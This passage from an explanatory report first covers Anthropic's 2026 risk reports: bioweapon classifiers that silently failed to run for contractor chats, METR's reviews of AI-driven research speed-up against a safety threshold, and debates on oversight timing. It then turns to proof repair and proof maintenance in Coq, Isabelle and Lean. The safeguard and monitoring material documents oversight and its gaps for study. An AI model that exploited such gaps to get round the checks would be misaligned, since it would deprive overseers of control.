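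In its scheduled review, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report covered the period up to 15 July, a month before its publication on 14 August.

Anthropic also disclosed a safeguard that had failed without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with the people it hired to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so a count of blocked conversations would have been zero and looked reassuring. Measuring the share of conversations scanned would have revealed the fault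 at once.

Anthropic later used one of its models to search the transcripts and found 1,197 that looked high-risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from attempts to test the safeguards, so the gap may have done little harm. Even so, Anthropic had relied on a missing safeguard for eleven months.

### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed the claims in both of Anthropic's 2026 reports about the risks of AI automating research. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had used a staff survey that METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and had counted a missing response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence,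 including its own tests of the model. The claim was probably already true in February, even though Anthropic's argument did not establish it.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than a factor of two. That factor matters because of a threshold in the company's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions are both met: it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly explains the increase.

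According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

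New evidence made the August wording look worse. Between August and October, METR studied internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, but called this estimate subjective.

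The August statement may still have been true, because these figures describe October and the range includes values well below two. The fault was in how Anthropic summarised its evidence. Its estimate was close to the threshold and it had a specific reason to doubt which side the true value was on, but its public statement left out that doubt.

The episode also shows that a measurement is hard to use as a trigger when its uncertainty is wider than its distance from the limit. More data of the same kind might not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed a factor of two, so the outcome depended on who was judging. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concluded that it had. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from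 future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic also decided how much of the evidence the public could see. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get any assessment at all, but urged Congress to obtain the full version.

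### Reopening too often or too late

Companies point to the burden of more checking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts lower margins and longer waits for new models. OpenAI also argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. It has proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that it left the exact threshold open.

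Reopening the argument frequently can also harm safety. If a pharmacist needs one minute to mark each answer, a full run of 3,000 questions takes 50 hours, and testing monthly updates would take 600 hours a year. Even an update that fixes a dangerous fault has to wait for the test. People who review nearly identical versions every month may also start to approve them by habit, and the review would then lose much of its benefit.

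Critics of the companies worry more about delay. Brinsa argues that if a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. METR's estimate strengthens Brinsa's argument. If models are improving twice as fast, a review every six months now has to cover about as much progress as a yearly review did before. Reopening the assurance argument on time is also not enough if the reviewers don't act on what they find. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report several times concedes a version of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged.

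The cost argument is strongest against repeating the whole assessment after every change, which neither the Code nor OpenAI's framework requires. It is weaker against cheap, frequent checks that can trigger a fuller review. Cost also creates a conflict of interest, because the people who judge whether a change is "material" usually work for the company that would pay for the reassessment.

A rule that restricts the system first and investigates afterwards would reduce that conflict. The hospital could automatically stop the assistant from answering dosing questions whenever an indicator crosses its limit, and let only a pharmacist from outside the project turn the feature back on. With the alarm at 3 dangerous answers in 1,000, an assistant exactly at the hospital's limit would lose the feature about once every 20 months, and one that gave dangerous answers to 1 question in 10,000 would almost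 never lose it.

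## How does proof repair work in Coq and Isabelle?

When the hospital reopens its argument, people have to judge which steps still hold. In a proof assistant, the kernel checks the steps, so researchers can concentrate on repair. Most research on automatic repair has used Coq (now Rocq). Isabelle users have relied more on writing proofs that still work after a change.

### A true theorem with a broken proof

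In Coq's standard library, a list is either empty or an item placed in front of another list. These two ways of making a list are called its constructors, and the definition gives them in a fixed order. The library also contains a proof that joining two lists and reversing the result gives the reverse of the second list followed by the reverse of the first. For example, joining [1, 2] and [3] and then reversing the result gives [3, 2, 1], which is [3] followed by [2, 1].

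The proof uses induction. It covers the case where the first list is empty, then assumes the theorem for a list l and derives it for l with one more item, a, in front. Writing + for joining lists:

reverse([a] + l + y) = reverse(l + y) + [a] = reverse(y) + reverse(l) + [a] = reverse(y) + reverse([a] + l)

The assumption about l justifies the middle step.

Engineers rarely write out such a proof in full. They write a script of commands called tactics, and Coq fills in the details. When the script uses induction, Coq produces one goal for each constructor, in the order the definition lists them. The commands that follow handle the empty list first and then the longer list.

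Suppose somebody swaps the two constructors in the definition of a list. Lists behave as before, and the theorem is still true. But Coq now produces the goal for the nonempty list first, so the commands meant for the empty list run on the wrong goal and the proof fails.

*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain why mending the script directly is hard. Even this short script has six lines, which could go in 720 different orders, and tactics aren't labelled with the goals they were meant for. Putting the lines in the right order isn't enough, because the names for the extra item and the shorter list in the induction command also have to move.

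### Reusing one repair with PUMPKIN PATCH

PUMPKIN PATCH, a prototype from 2018, starts from a repair an engineer has already made. Suppose the hospital's engineers have proved that their filter never passes a dose more than 1 mg above the listed maximum, which allows for rounding. Thirty other proofs use this result. The engineers then remove the allowance, so the new result is that the filter never passes a dose above the maximum. The conclusions of the thirty proofs are still true, but the proofs fail because they need "at most the maximum plus 1" and the new result provides "at most the maximum".

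An engineer fixes one proof by adding the missing step, which is that a dose no greater than the maximum is also no greater than the maximum plus 1. PUMPKIN PATCH compares the old and new versions of that proof and tries to extract a general form of the step. This general form is the patch, and it should also work in the other 29 proofs.

According to its documentation, *PUMPKIN PATCH* finds patches but doesn't apply them, so the engineer still has to do that. The documentation recommends adding the patches to Coq's hint database, a collection of facts that Coq tries automatically, so that other proofs need only refer to the new result. By default, the tool also has very limited support for proofs that use pattern matching or recursion, which are common in Coq. Ringer and colleagues add that the prototype could not handle changes in the structure of a type.

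A patch also has to prove something true. If the engineers had raised the allowance to 2 mg, no search would find a patch, because "at most the maximum plus 2" does not imply "at most the maximum plus 1".

### Repairing the swapped list with PUMPKIN Pi

Ringer and colleagues built PUMPKIN Pi to repair proofs after a type changes. It works on the proof term, the detailed record of a proof that Coq builds when it runs a script. Coq's kernel checks this term, not the script. Proof terms are hard to read, but they have a regular structure that a program can transform reliably.

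The repair depends on a type equivalence, which is a pair of functions that convert between the old and new types without losing anything. If "forth" converts an old list to a new one and "back" does the reverse, then:

back(forth(x)) = x for every old list x

forth(back(y)) = y for every new list y

For the swapped list, PUMPKIN Pi finds both functions and proves both equations automatically.

An engineer could keep the old proofs working by using the two functions to convert each new list to an old one whenever a proof needed it. Computer scientists use the term "transport" for moving results across an equivalence. Transporting proofs by converting lists, though, would leave the old type in the library for good. PUMPKIN Pi instead produces proofs that don't mention the old type, so the engineer can delete it.

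To do so it needs a configuration, which breaks the equivalence down into matching operations on the two types. For the list, the configuration amounts to this:

| Operation | On the old list | On the new list |
|---|---|---|
| Make an empty list | First constructor | Second constructor |
| Put an item in front of a list | Second constructor | First constructor |
| Prove something about every list | Induction, empty case first | Induction, with the cases rearranged so that the empty case still comes first |

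PUMPKIN Pi can work out the configuration by itself for four classes of change, including reordered constructors. For other changes the engineer writes it.

PUMPKIN Pi next transforms the proof term. The theorem about reversing depends on the function that joins two lists. PUMPKIN Pi first rewrites this function in terms of the shared operations, so "second constructor" becomes "put an item in front". It then replaces each operation on old lists with the matching operation on new lists. Finally, it expands the shared operations, so "put an item in front" becomes "first constructor". It transforms the theorem and its proof in the same way.

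The result is a valid proof term, but engineers maintain scripts. PUMPKIN Pi therefore decompiles the term by translating its parts back into tactics. For example, it turns a use of the induction principle into an induction command and a use of an equation into a rewriting command. A second pass removes clutter and can reuse tactics from the old script. The new script for the theorem about reversing works, and it handles the longer list first and the empty list second. A single command can repair the whole list module of the standard library.

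Decompiled scripts don't always work. Ringer and colleagues chose to produce readable scripts that might need correction rather than ugly ones that were certain to run. If a script fails, the engineer can still use the proof term.

### Unary and binary numbers

Swapping constructors is about the simplest change. It is harder to replace unary numbers, which are easy to reason about, with binary numbers, which are much faster to compute with. Coq's unary numbers have two constructors, zero and "one more than", so 5 is "one more than" applied five times to zero. Binary numbers have a different structure, in which 5 is 101.

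The configuration can still match them by pairing "one more than" with an ordinary function that adds 1 to a binary number, and unary induction with a form of induction on binary numbers that also goes up one at a time.

Repair is harder when facts no longer hold by calculation alone. With unary numbers, Coq can confirm that (n + 1) + m equals (n + m) + 1 by running the definition of addition, so a proof can use the fact without mentioning it. Somebody has to prove the same fact as a theorem for binary numbers. The configuration therefore includes a proof of how binary induction behaves, and PUMPKIN Pi inserts it wherever the old proof relied on calculation. Ringer and colleagues had to mark those places by hand, which they call "formulaic, but tricky".

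The repaired addition function was also slow because it still counted up one at a time. The researchers proved that it always gives the same answer as the library's fast binary addition, then carried the repaired theorems over to the fast version. The work took about as long as earlier manual repairs.

### How much work the tool saved

The amount of work PUMPKIN Pi saved varied widely across the eight case studies in the 2021 paper. It saved the most when the researchers replaced lists with vectors, which are lists whose type includes their length. With the tool's help, they wrote proofs in hours that they had struggled with for days, though the suggested scripts needed revision. An engineer at the software company Galois used the tool while verifying part of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and reported that it took time to learn but helped later. The engineer was rarely willing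 to wait more than ten seconds for a result, so Ringer and colleagues made the tool store and reuse its intermediate work.

In other cases, PUMPKIN Pi showed no benefit. In one, from a user study, an engineer had reordered the constructors of a small programming language. The tool repaired everything, but the original scripts would have worked anyway. The same engineer had also added a new constructor, and the tool was no faster than the engineer at handling that change. There are only a few cases, and the tool's developers carried out most of them, so the results are better evidence of what the tool can do than of how much time it would save a typical team.

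### When one value has several forms

A type equivalence requires every old value to match exactly one new value. Many useful changes don't meet this condition. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (Viola, Fan and Ringer, 2025; first posted in 2023) extends PUMPKIN Pi to some of these changes.

One example is a queue. A simple program stores the queue as one list, adding items at the front and removing them from the back. Removal is slow because the program has to go through the whole list to reach the end. A faster program adds items to the front of one list and removes them from the front of another. When the list for removals is empty, the program refills it by reversing the list of additions. If a joined the queue first, then b, then c, the simple program stores [c, b, a]. The faster one might store [c, b, a] and an empty list, [c] and [a, b], or one of two other combinations,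 depending on when it last reversed.

A quotient type solves this by treating all four combinations as the same value. Coq has no built-in quotient types, so Viola and colleagues use setoids. A setoid is a type together with a rule for when two of its values count as the same. For queues, two pairs of lists count as the same if they hold the same items in the same order of arrival.

The rule creates extra work because a proof can replace one value with another that counts as the same only if the functions involved give equivalent results for equivalent inputs. A function that returned the length of the list of additions would fail this condition, because it would return 3 for one form of the queue above and 1 for another. The extended tool automatically proved that adding and removing items meet the condition, but the researchers had to write the proofs for two helper functions. No program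 could automate these proofs for every function, because the general problem is undecidable.

The hospital's filter fails the same kind of test on the tablet doses in version 1.1. It should treat doses with the same total alike, but with a maximum of 500 mg it passes 4 × 250 mg and blocks 1 × 1,000 mg. Trying to prove that the filter follows this rule would have exposed the fault. A filter repaired across the equivalence would multiply the number of tablets by their strength before comparing the total with the maximum.

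### What a repaired proof guarantees

Coq's kernel checks every proof term that PUMPKIN Pi produces, so engineers can confirm that a proof is valid without trusting the tool. But the tool also generates the repaired theorem statement, and the kernel cannot check whether that statement corresponds to the original.

Ringer and colleagues set out conditions that a configuration must meet for the old and new versions to correspond, but PUMPKIN Pi doesn't prove all of them for each repair. Viola and colleagues gave the first machine-checked proofs that particular repairs were correct. They used Cubical Agda, a proof assistant that treats equivalent types as equal, which let them state as a theorem that a repaired proof corresponds to the original. Their examples included addition and the proof that a + b equals b + a. They did these repairs by hand, following PUMPKIN Pi's method, because the tool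 runs only in Coq.

*Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (Plante, Paul and colleagues, 2027) gives a more general answer, proving that a repair configuration is an algebra isomorphism. An algebra here is a type with a chosen set of operations for building its values. For example, unary numbers form an algebra with zero and an operation that adds 1, and so do binary numbers. An isomorphism is a reversible conversion between algebras that preserves their operations. In this example, it converts zero to zero, and if it converts n to m, it converts n + 1 to m + 1.

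Both algebras also have a property called initiality. Roughly, the operations produce every value, and each value in only one way. Once the engineer has matched the operations, there is therefore exactly one conversion between the algebras. If zero goes to zero and "one more than" goes to "add 1", unary 5 can only go to binary 101. The matching therefore also determines what the repaired program or theorem means.

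The same result explains why a repaired proof can do without the old type. Consider a function that tests whether a number is zero. Its content is two answers: "true" for zero and "false" for one more than anything. Neither answer depends on how the computer stores numbers. Plante and colleagues write γ for this content, fold for the function that applies it to a whole type, and φ for the conversion from old to new:

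fold_old(γ) = fold_new(γ) ∘ φ

In words, running the old function on a number gives the same result as converting the number and running the new function on the result. Repair keeps γ and changes only the type it applies to. Plante and colleagues had wondered why repair could remove the old type, and credit Anthropic's Claude with connecting that question to this equation.

A repaired theorem is the same claim as the original, but about the new values that correspond to the old ones. For example, if the old proof established that every queue returns items in order of arrival, the new proof establishes this for the new queues.

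The guarantee depends on matching the right operations. Suppose the filter returns one of two verdicts, "pass" or "block", and an engineer swaps their order in the definition. Both are plain constants, so a tool that uses only their types cannot determine which old verdict corresponds to which new one. If the engineer matches "pass" with "block", the repaired filter blocks every safe dose and passes every dangerous one. The theorem that every dose the filter passes is within range becomes the theorem that every dose it blocks is within range, which is true of the repaired filter, and the kernel accepts the proof. When several orders are possible, PUMPKIN Pi lists them for the engineer to choose from. Plante and colleagues also leave it to engineers and their tools to find a useful configuration.

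Their theorem is about configurations, and they did not verify the code that rewrites proof terms. An engineer should therefore still read the repaired theorem statement, which is usually much shorter than its proof. The new theory is likely to matter more for future tools. Earlier work assumed that repair was correct only if univalence held, the principle that equivalent types are equal. Univalence contradicts the logic of the proof assistant Lean. Plante and colleagues' theory does not need it, so the same kind of repair could work in Lean. They also extend the theory to types for endless data, such as a continuous stream of sensor readings, which no existing repair tool handles.

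### Why many Isabelle proofs survive

Isabelle's users need this kind of repair less because they often leave the details of a proof to automatic search. An Isabelle proof of the theorem about reversing lists can be a single line that applies induction to the first list and then runs the automatic prover on every goal. That line does not depend on the order of the constructors, so swapping them would not break it.

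For longer proofs, Isabelle has a structured language in which users write out the intermediate facts and label each case by its constructor, so the order of the cases doesn't matter. If a change breaks a proof, the failure usually appears next to a fact that a person can read, whereas a broken Coq script may run for several more commands before one fails.

Paulson (2000), in *Set Theory for Verification*, draws on experience with early versions of Isabelle, before it had the structured language. He reports that proofs that spell out each logical step fail after the slightest change to a definition or axiom, while automatic tools generally adapt. His example is a lemma about two sets, A and B: if their union has at least m + n elements, then A has at least m elements or B has at least n. The proof took 28 commands and most of the roughly nine hours he spent on a larger result, Ramsey's theorem.

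Paulson later noticed that m + n − 1 elements are enough. For instance, if A has at most 2 elements and B at most 3, their union has at most 5, so a union of 6 guarantees that A has at least 3 or B at least 4. Paulson changed the statement of the lemma and reran the old proof, and all 28 commands worked unedited. They still worked because every goal containing the extra "− 1" went to Isabelle's simplifier, which already had general rules for arithmetic. The rest of the proof of Ramsey's theorem needed only slight changes.

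This is one example from Isabelle's creator, Paulson, who calls it "partly luck". In the same paper, Isabelle's automatic prover finds the key step of Cantor's theorem, that a set always has more subsets than elements, in about five seconds, but the search fails on other, equivalent wordings of the theorem. Automatic search can therefore work after a change in meaning and fail after a change in wording, whereas transport is designed to handle changes in form.

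Paulson also made proofs more durable by choosing definitions carefully. In set theory, mathematicians represent the ordered pair (a, b) as a particular set of sets. An earlier definition of "the first element of a pair" extracted the element directly from that set, so a different representation would have broken it. Paulson defined it as the unique x for which the pair equals (x, y) for some y. Proofs about first elements then depend on only one fact about pairs, that two pairs are equal exactly when their corresponding elements are equal. If somebody changes the representation, only the proof of that fact needs repair. Engineers who write contracts between the modules of a safety argument aim to limit repairs in the same way.

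Some Coq users write highly automated proofs too. Ringer and colleagues point out that a change then mainly affects the automation, which can be hard to debug when it fails and can produce large proof terms that are slow to check.

Isabelle also has a Transfer package, which moves theorems from one type to another. It isn't yet a repair tool in the sense that PUMPKIN Pi is, because both types have to stay in the library. Ringer and colleagues suggest that a repair tool for Isabelle could record full proof terms, transform them and decompile the result, as PUMPKIN Pi does.

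### Changes that need new mathematics

Transport can carry over only what the old proofs established. The version of Paulson's lemma with m + n − 1 is stronger than the original, so no equivalence between types could have produced it. Isabelle's automation had to find new reasoning, even though the commands were the same. Transport and automation therefore complement each other, and many real changes need both.

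| Change | What transport carries over | What somebody still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the constructors of a list | Everything | Nothing |
| Replace unary numbers with binary ones | Theorems about the slow addition function | That fast addition gives the same answers |
| Replace lists with vectors of length n | The theorems about lists | That each list has length n |
| Add a new kind of expression to a programming language | The cases for the old kinds | The cases for the new kind |
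| Let the filter pass doses up to 10% above the maximum | Results that don't depend on the limit | A different theorem, because the old one is false |

When a language gains a new kind of expression, the engineer can describe the new language to PUMPKIN Pi as the old one plus the addition. The tool then repairs the old part and leaves the new cases as goals. Ringer and colleagues found that the repaired functions were inefficient, but they could use these functions to check that faster, handwritten versions still treated the old expressions correctly.

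The change to the filter's limit, by contrast, makes the theorem that every dose the filter passes is within the listed range false. If the maximum is 500 mg, for example, the new filter passes 540 mg. No repair of the proof can or should succeed. The engineers can restore the old filter, or they can prove the weaker theorem that every dose is within 10% of the range. The weaker theorem is easy to prove, but only the pharmacists can decide whether the doses it allows would be safe for patients.

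When a proof fails, engineers often don't know what kind of change caused it. If they find an equivalence between the old and new types, they know that the old results still hold in their new form. If they can't find one, the theorem might be false, or it might be true but need a new proof. Language models can search for that proof without an equivalence, but then nothing guarantees that the repaired theorem corresponds in meaning to the original.

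## What does maintaining very large proofs cost, and what keeps the cost down?

Tools like PUMPKIN Pi can repair proofs after certain kinds of change, but that is only a small part of maintaining a million lines of proof. People still have to find out what broke and decide whether to change the proof or the statement. Three long-lived proof collections give some idea of how much work this takes.

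seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. In 2009, its developers completed an Isabelle proof that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires. The Archive of Formal Proofs collects Isabelle proofs by many authors, about both mathematics and software. Mathlib is the main mathematical library for Lean.

| | seL4 proofs | Archive of Formal Proofs | Mathlib |
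|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 200,000 lines in 2009, over 1 million by 2021 | 4.8 million lines in 2025 | 140,000 lines in 2019, 1.9 million in 2025 |
| What forces repairs | New kernel features, new hardware, new versions of Isabelle | New versions of Isabelle | Monthly Lean releases and constant redesign of the library |
| Who makes them | A specialist verification team | Developers who adapt the Archive along with Isabelle | Contributors, with about 30 maintainers approving changes |

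Andronick (2019) says in *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target* that there is no such thing as "the seL4 proof". There are separate proofs of correctness, confidentiality and other properties, each for particular versions of the kernel. Andronick's *The seL4 Verification Journey* reports that by 2022 the proofs covered three processor architectures and work on a fourth had begun. One change to the kernel may therefore require repairs to several proofs.

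Mathlib has grown much faster than its group of maintainers. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports 11 maintainers, or about 13,000 lines per maintainer. The figures in *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) give about 63,000 lines each. The real increase may be smaller, because the earlier count excludes blank lines and comments. About 1,500 proposed changes were open in 2025, though some were waiting for their authors rather than a reviewer.

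Researchers have published less about the labour that goes into the Archive. *Isabelle as Systems Platform* (2024) reports that developers often need to change Isabelle and the Archive together, but their old build server could test changes to only one repository at a time, so they wrote a new server.

### What a change to seL4 costs

The first seL4 correctness proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for the kernel itself. Nearly half of the proof effort went into general tools that later projects could reuse. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) also reports how much effort it took to update the proofs after particular changes.

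| Change | Size of the change | Work on the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day of programming | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day of design and programming | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Fast path for messages between programs | A substantial optimisation | About 5 person-months |
| Reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
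| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype's code modified and another 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |

The reply capabilities took 17% of the original proof effort, and the much larger change in the last row took 32%. Relative to the amount of code involved, the reply capabilities took about five times as much effort as the larger change.

Adding reply capabilities took a lot of work because so many proofs relied on the behaviour they changed. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions, but it creates a reply capability whenever a program receives a message and deletes it after one use. The engineers had to prove that this was safe on many new paths through the code, and some of the conditions they needed turned out to be false. They then had to change some of the kernel's invariants, which are facts that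 must hold before and after every system call, and prove the new ones for the whole kernel.

Changing the specification can take a lot of work even when the kernel gains no new feature. To prove confidentiality, the team had to rewrite the specification so that it allowed only one behaviour in each situation. Rewriting it and repairing the correctness proofs took 18.5 person-months, almost as much as the 20.4 person-months spent on the confidentiality proofs.

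Klein and colleagues say they cannot quantify in general how much effort a change takes. The effort figures for the fast path and the rewritten specification come from careful records, but the rest are rough estimates. The people who repaired the proof had also written much of it, so a new team might need longer.

The work of repairing proofs also discourages people from changing the code. In 2014, the verified kernel took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, and the fastest unverified version took 188. The team could in principle have verified the faster version, but the extra speed did not necessarily justify the work. But the proof also removes one common reason to change the code, because engineers no longer have to fix implementation bugs.

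AI agents have made some of this work much faster. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes agents maintaining a proof about the compiled code of xv6, a small teaching operating system. Any change to the source moved addresses that appeared in the proofs, so a typical update altered 2,822 lines of specification and proof. The median update took only 35 minutes of agent time, because nearly all the edits were mechanical. The longest took 12.2 hours, because the C code had gained a new check that required a change to the specification, and most of the kernel's addresses had moved too. The number of edited lines is therefore a poor guide to how hard a repair is.

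### Longer statements need much longer proofs

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, looked for a way to predict the size of a proof before anyone writes it. They analysed 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof, taken from seL4 and the two largest software verification projects in the Archive. The size of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement:

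proof size ≈ k × (statement size)²

Here k is a constant, so a statement twice as long needs a proof about four times as long. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of proof engineering, also reports evidence that effort grows in proportion to proof size.

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), by the designers of the seL4-based operating system LionsOS, concludes that engineers should build systems from small parts with simple specifications. If the square law held for whole specifications, one of size 100 would need 10,000 units of proof, while ten separate ones of size 10 would need 1,000 in total. Describing how the parts connect would reduce the difference. If it added 5 to each specification, the total would be 2,250.

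That conclusion goes beyond the data, because the study compared individual lemmas with their proofs and did not measure the effort of verifying whole systems. Longer statements may also tend to be about harder subjects, in which case splitting them up would save less work. The study also measured finished proofs, not repairs. The reply capabilities were a small change that took a lot of work because of what depended on it, and the size of a statement does not measure those dependencies.

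### How Coq users repair proofs as they work

Most records of proof maintenance show only the finished repair. *REPLICA* (Ringer, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that also captures the steps in between by recording everything a user sends to Coq. The tool collected a month of data from hundreds of sessions by eight users, who ranged from intermediate to expert.

*Proof Repair* (Ringer, 2021) reports that when a proof broke, the users went back to an earlier point in the file 75% of the time and changed something there, such as a specification. A tool that edits only the broken proof would therefore miss most of these repairs, but one that can also edit specifications could change what the theorem means.

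Many changes were repetitive. One expert wrapped two arguments of a lemma in a new constructor, then made similar edits to ten other definitions and lemmas. Five lemmas broke after this change, and for four of them the expert either abandoned the proof or told Coq to accept the lemma without one. The expert may have meant to return to some of these later. With only eight volunteers, the study can't establish how often experts give up, but it does show that repetitive changes can be hard even for experts.

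### Rechecking after every change

The seL4 team's server checks the proofs after every change and identifies the parts that need repair. It also records which version of the proofs applies to which version of the code, as Klein and Kolanski (2021) explain in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*. Similarly, in Mathlib, a program merges a change only if the whole library still passes its tests.

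Frequent checking works because engineers hear about a failure while they still remember the change and have only one change to suspect. It takes computing time, and much of the benefit is lost if the check is slow. *Regression Proving with Dependent Types* describes the usual frustration of editing a definition, starting to recheck everything, and learning much later that a seemingly unrelated proof has failed. Celik, Palmskog and Gligoric built iCoq to shorten the wait. It tracks which definitions and lemmas each proof depends on and rechecks only the proofs that a change could affect.

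A server can check only the proofs it has been given. Ringer describes a Coq developer who redefined the function that converts integers to real numbers. The change broke 18 proofs in Coq's standard library, and the developer could not fix all of them. The developer then made 12 more sets of changes to repair outside projects that Coq's team tests regularly. Other users discovered the problem when they upgraded and had to work out the repair themselves.

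An upgrade's version number is also a poor guide to how much will break. Lean Pool is an archive of 211 Lean projects that AI agents maintain. In *Lean Pool*, a paper that AI mostly wrote, Ilin (2026) counts how many projects failed to compile at each of six upgrades. One upgrade broke 44 of 59 projects and another broke 3 of 148. Even moving from a test release of Lean 4.34 to the finished version broke 97 of 191. The counts do not measure the work involved, since a project with one error counts the same as a project with hundreds.

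### Stable interfaces and deprecation periods

Engineers can avoid many repairs by making proofs depend on a small, stable description of a component instead of its details. The seL4 security proofs are about the kernel's abstract specification, not its C code. If an engineer optimises the C code and proves that it still matches the specification, the security proofs need no repair. Using the specification also made the proofs less work to write. The proof that programs cannot alter data without permission took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimates is about a tenth of the time a direct proof about the code would have taken.

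The seL4 team uses the same idea inside proofs. A proof can cite a named collection of facts about sizes instead of the definition of one size. An engineer who changes a size then updates the collection, and the proofs that cite it may not need editing.

The right interface is hard to choose in advance. Klein and Kolanski warn that designing interfaces takes expertise and foresight, and that a change that breaks one can take a lot of work. Researchers faced this problem when they wanted to prove that seL4 programs could not leak secrets through the timing of their actions. The original team had considered such a proof infeasible and had not designed for it. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), the new proof had to track which memory addresses the kernel touches. Adding this tracking to the existing specification would have meant that parts that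 had only read the kernel's state would also change it, which could have broken proofs throughout. The researchers therefore began with a separate model that left the existing proofs unchanged.

When an interface does have to change, a deprecation period gives users time to adapt. If Mathlib's contributors rename a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months, and Lean shows anyone who uses it a warning with the new name. Renamed files also stay available under their old names. The person who understands the change explains it once, so thousands of users don't have to work it out themselves. The Coq developer who redefined the conversion function had written a lemma relating the old definition to the new one, but users whose proofs broke did not know about it.

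Deprecation works well for renaming, which Baanen and colleagues say is among the most common changes. It requires little beyond keeping duplicates for a while. It can't preserve an old proof when a theorem's meaning has changed, and it didn't help when Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, because the two versions were incompatible. Mathlib's community moved about a million lines to Lean 4 in ten months with the help of an automatic translator. To save time, they left more than 5,000 notes marking places where the translation needed a workaround, and about 1,500 of these remained in 2025.

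### Automation that adapts

Automatic proof search can still succeed after small changes, as Paulson found with Ramsey's theorem. Proofs that use it are most fragile where they combine it with commands that need an exact result. Lean's simplifier, for example, rewrites a goal using every suitable fact. If the next command needs the goal in one particular form, the proof may break when somebody adds a new fact that lets the simplifier rewrite the goal further. Mathlib has a linter (a program that checks code for bad practices) that flags this combination. Another linter flags proofs whose branches aren't separated, because separating them makes a failure in one easy to locate.

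Flexible automation takes time to run whenever engineers recheck the library. The simplifier accounts for about 14% of the time Lean spends compiling Mathlib. Contributors sometimes replace a powerful search command with a narrower, faster one, which saves time but may adapt less well to changes. Custom automation also takes expertise to write, and Klein and Kolanski note that the people writing it have to anticipate the changes it will face.

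A correct proof can become too slow to maintain, because everyone who changes something it depends on has to wait for it to be rechecked. Mathlib's developers measure every change to the main library, and a program reports any measurement that moves by 5% or more. Most of the large savings have come from redesigning how definitions relate to each other, not from editing individual proofs. One redesign reduced the number of instructions needed to build the library by 19%.

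Shortening proofs does not reliably reduce build time. In one round of shortening, contributors removed 12,515 lines from Lean Pool, and building the whole archive then took about 5% longer. Another round removed 45,217 lines and cut the build time by only 3%. Each comparison used a single run before and after, so small differences may be noise, but line counts are a weak measure of maintenance burden.

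### Owners and reviewers

Each part of a large proof also needs someone responsible for it. seL4's kernel developers try out changes on an experimental branch and discuss them with the verification team before adding them to the main version. The people who will repair the proofs can then object to a change that would require a lot of proof work, or suggest one that would require less. In one case, knowledge of the invariants reduced an optimisation from about 20 lines of code to one.

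Mathlib spreads responsibility more widely. Its maintainers specialise in different areas, and experienced reviewers outside that group can recommend changes for approval. About a third of the changes merged in the year before the 2025 paper had been recommended this way. Mathlib also keeps a list of reviewers' interests, and was trialling a program that uses it to assign each proposal to a suitable reviewer. Long waits in one area show the maintainers where they need to recruit.

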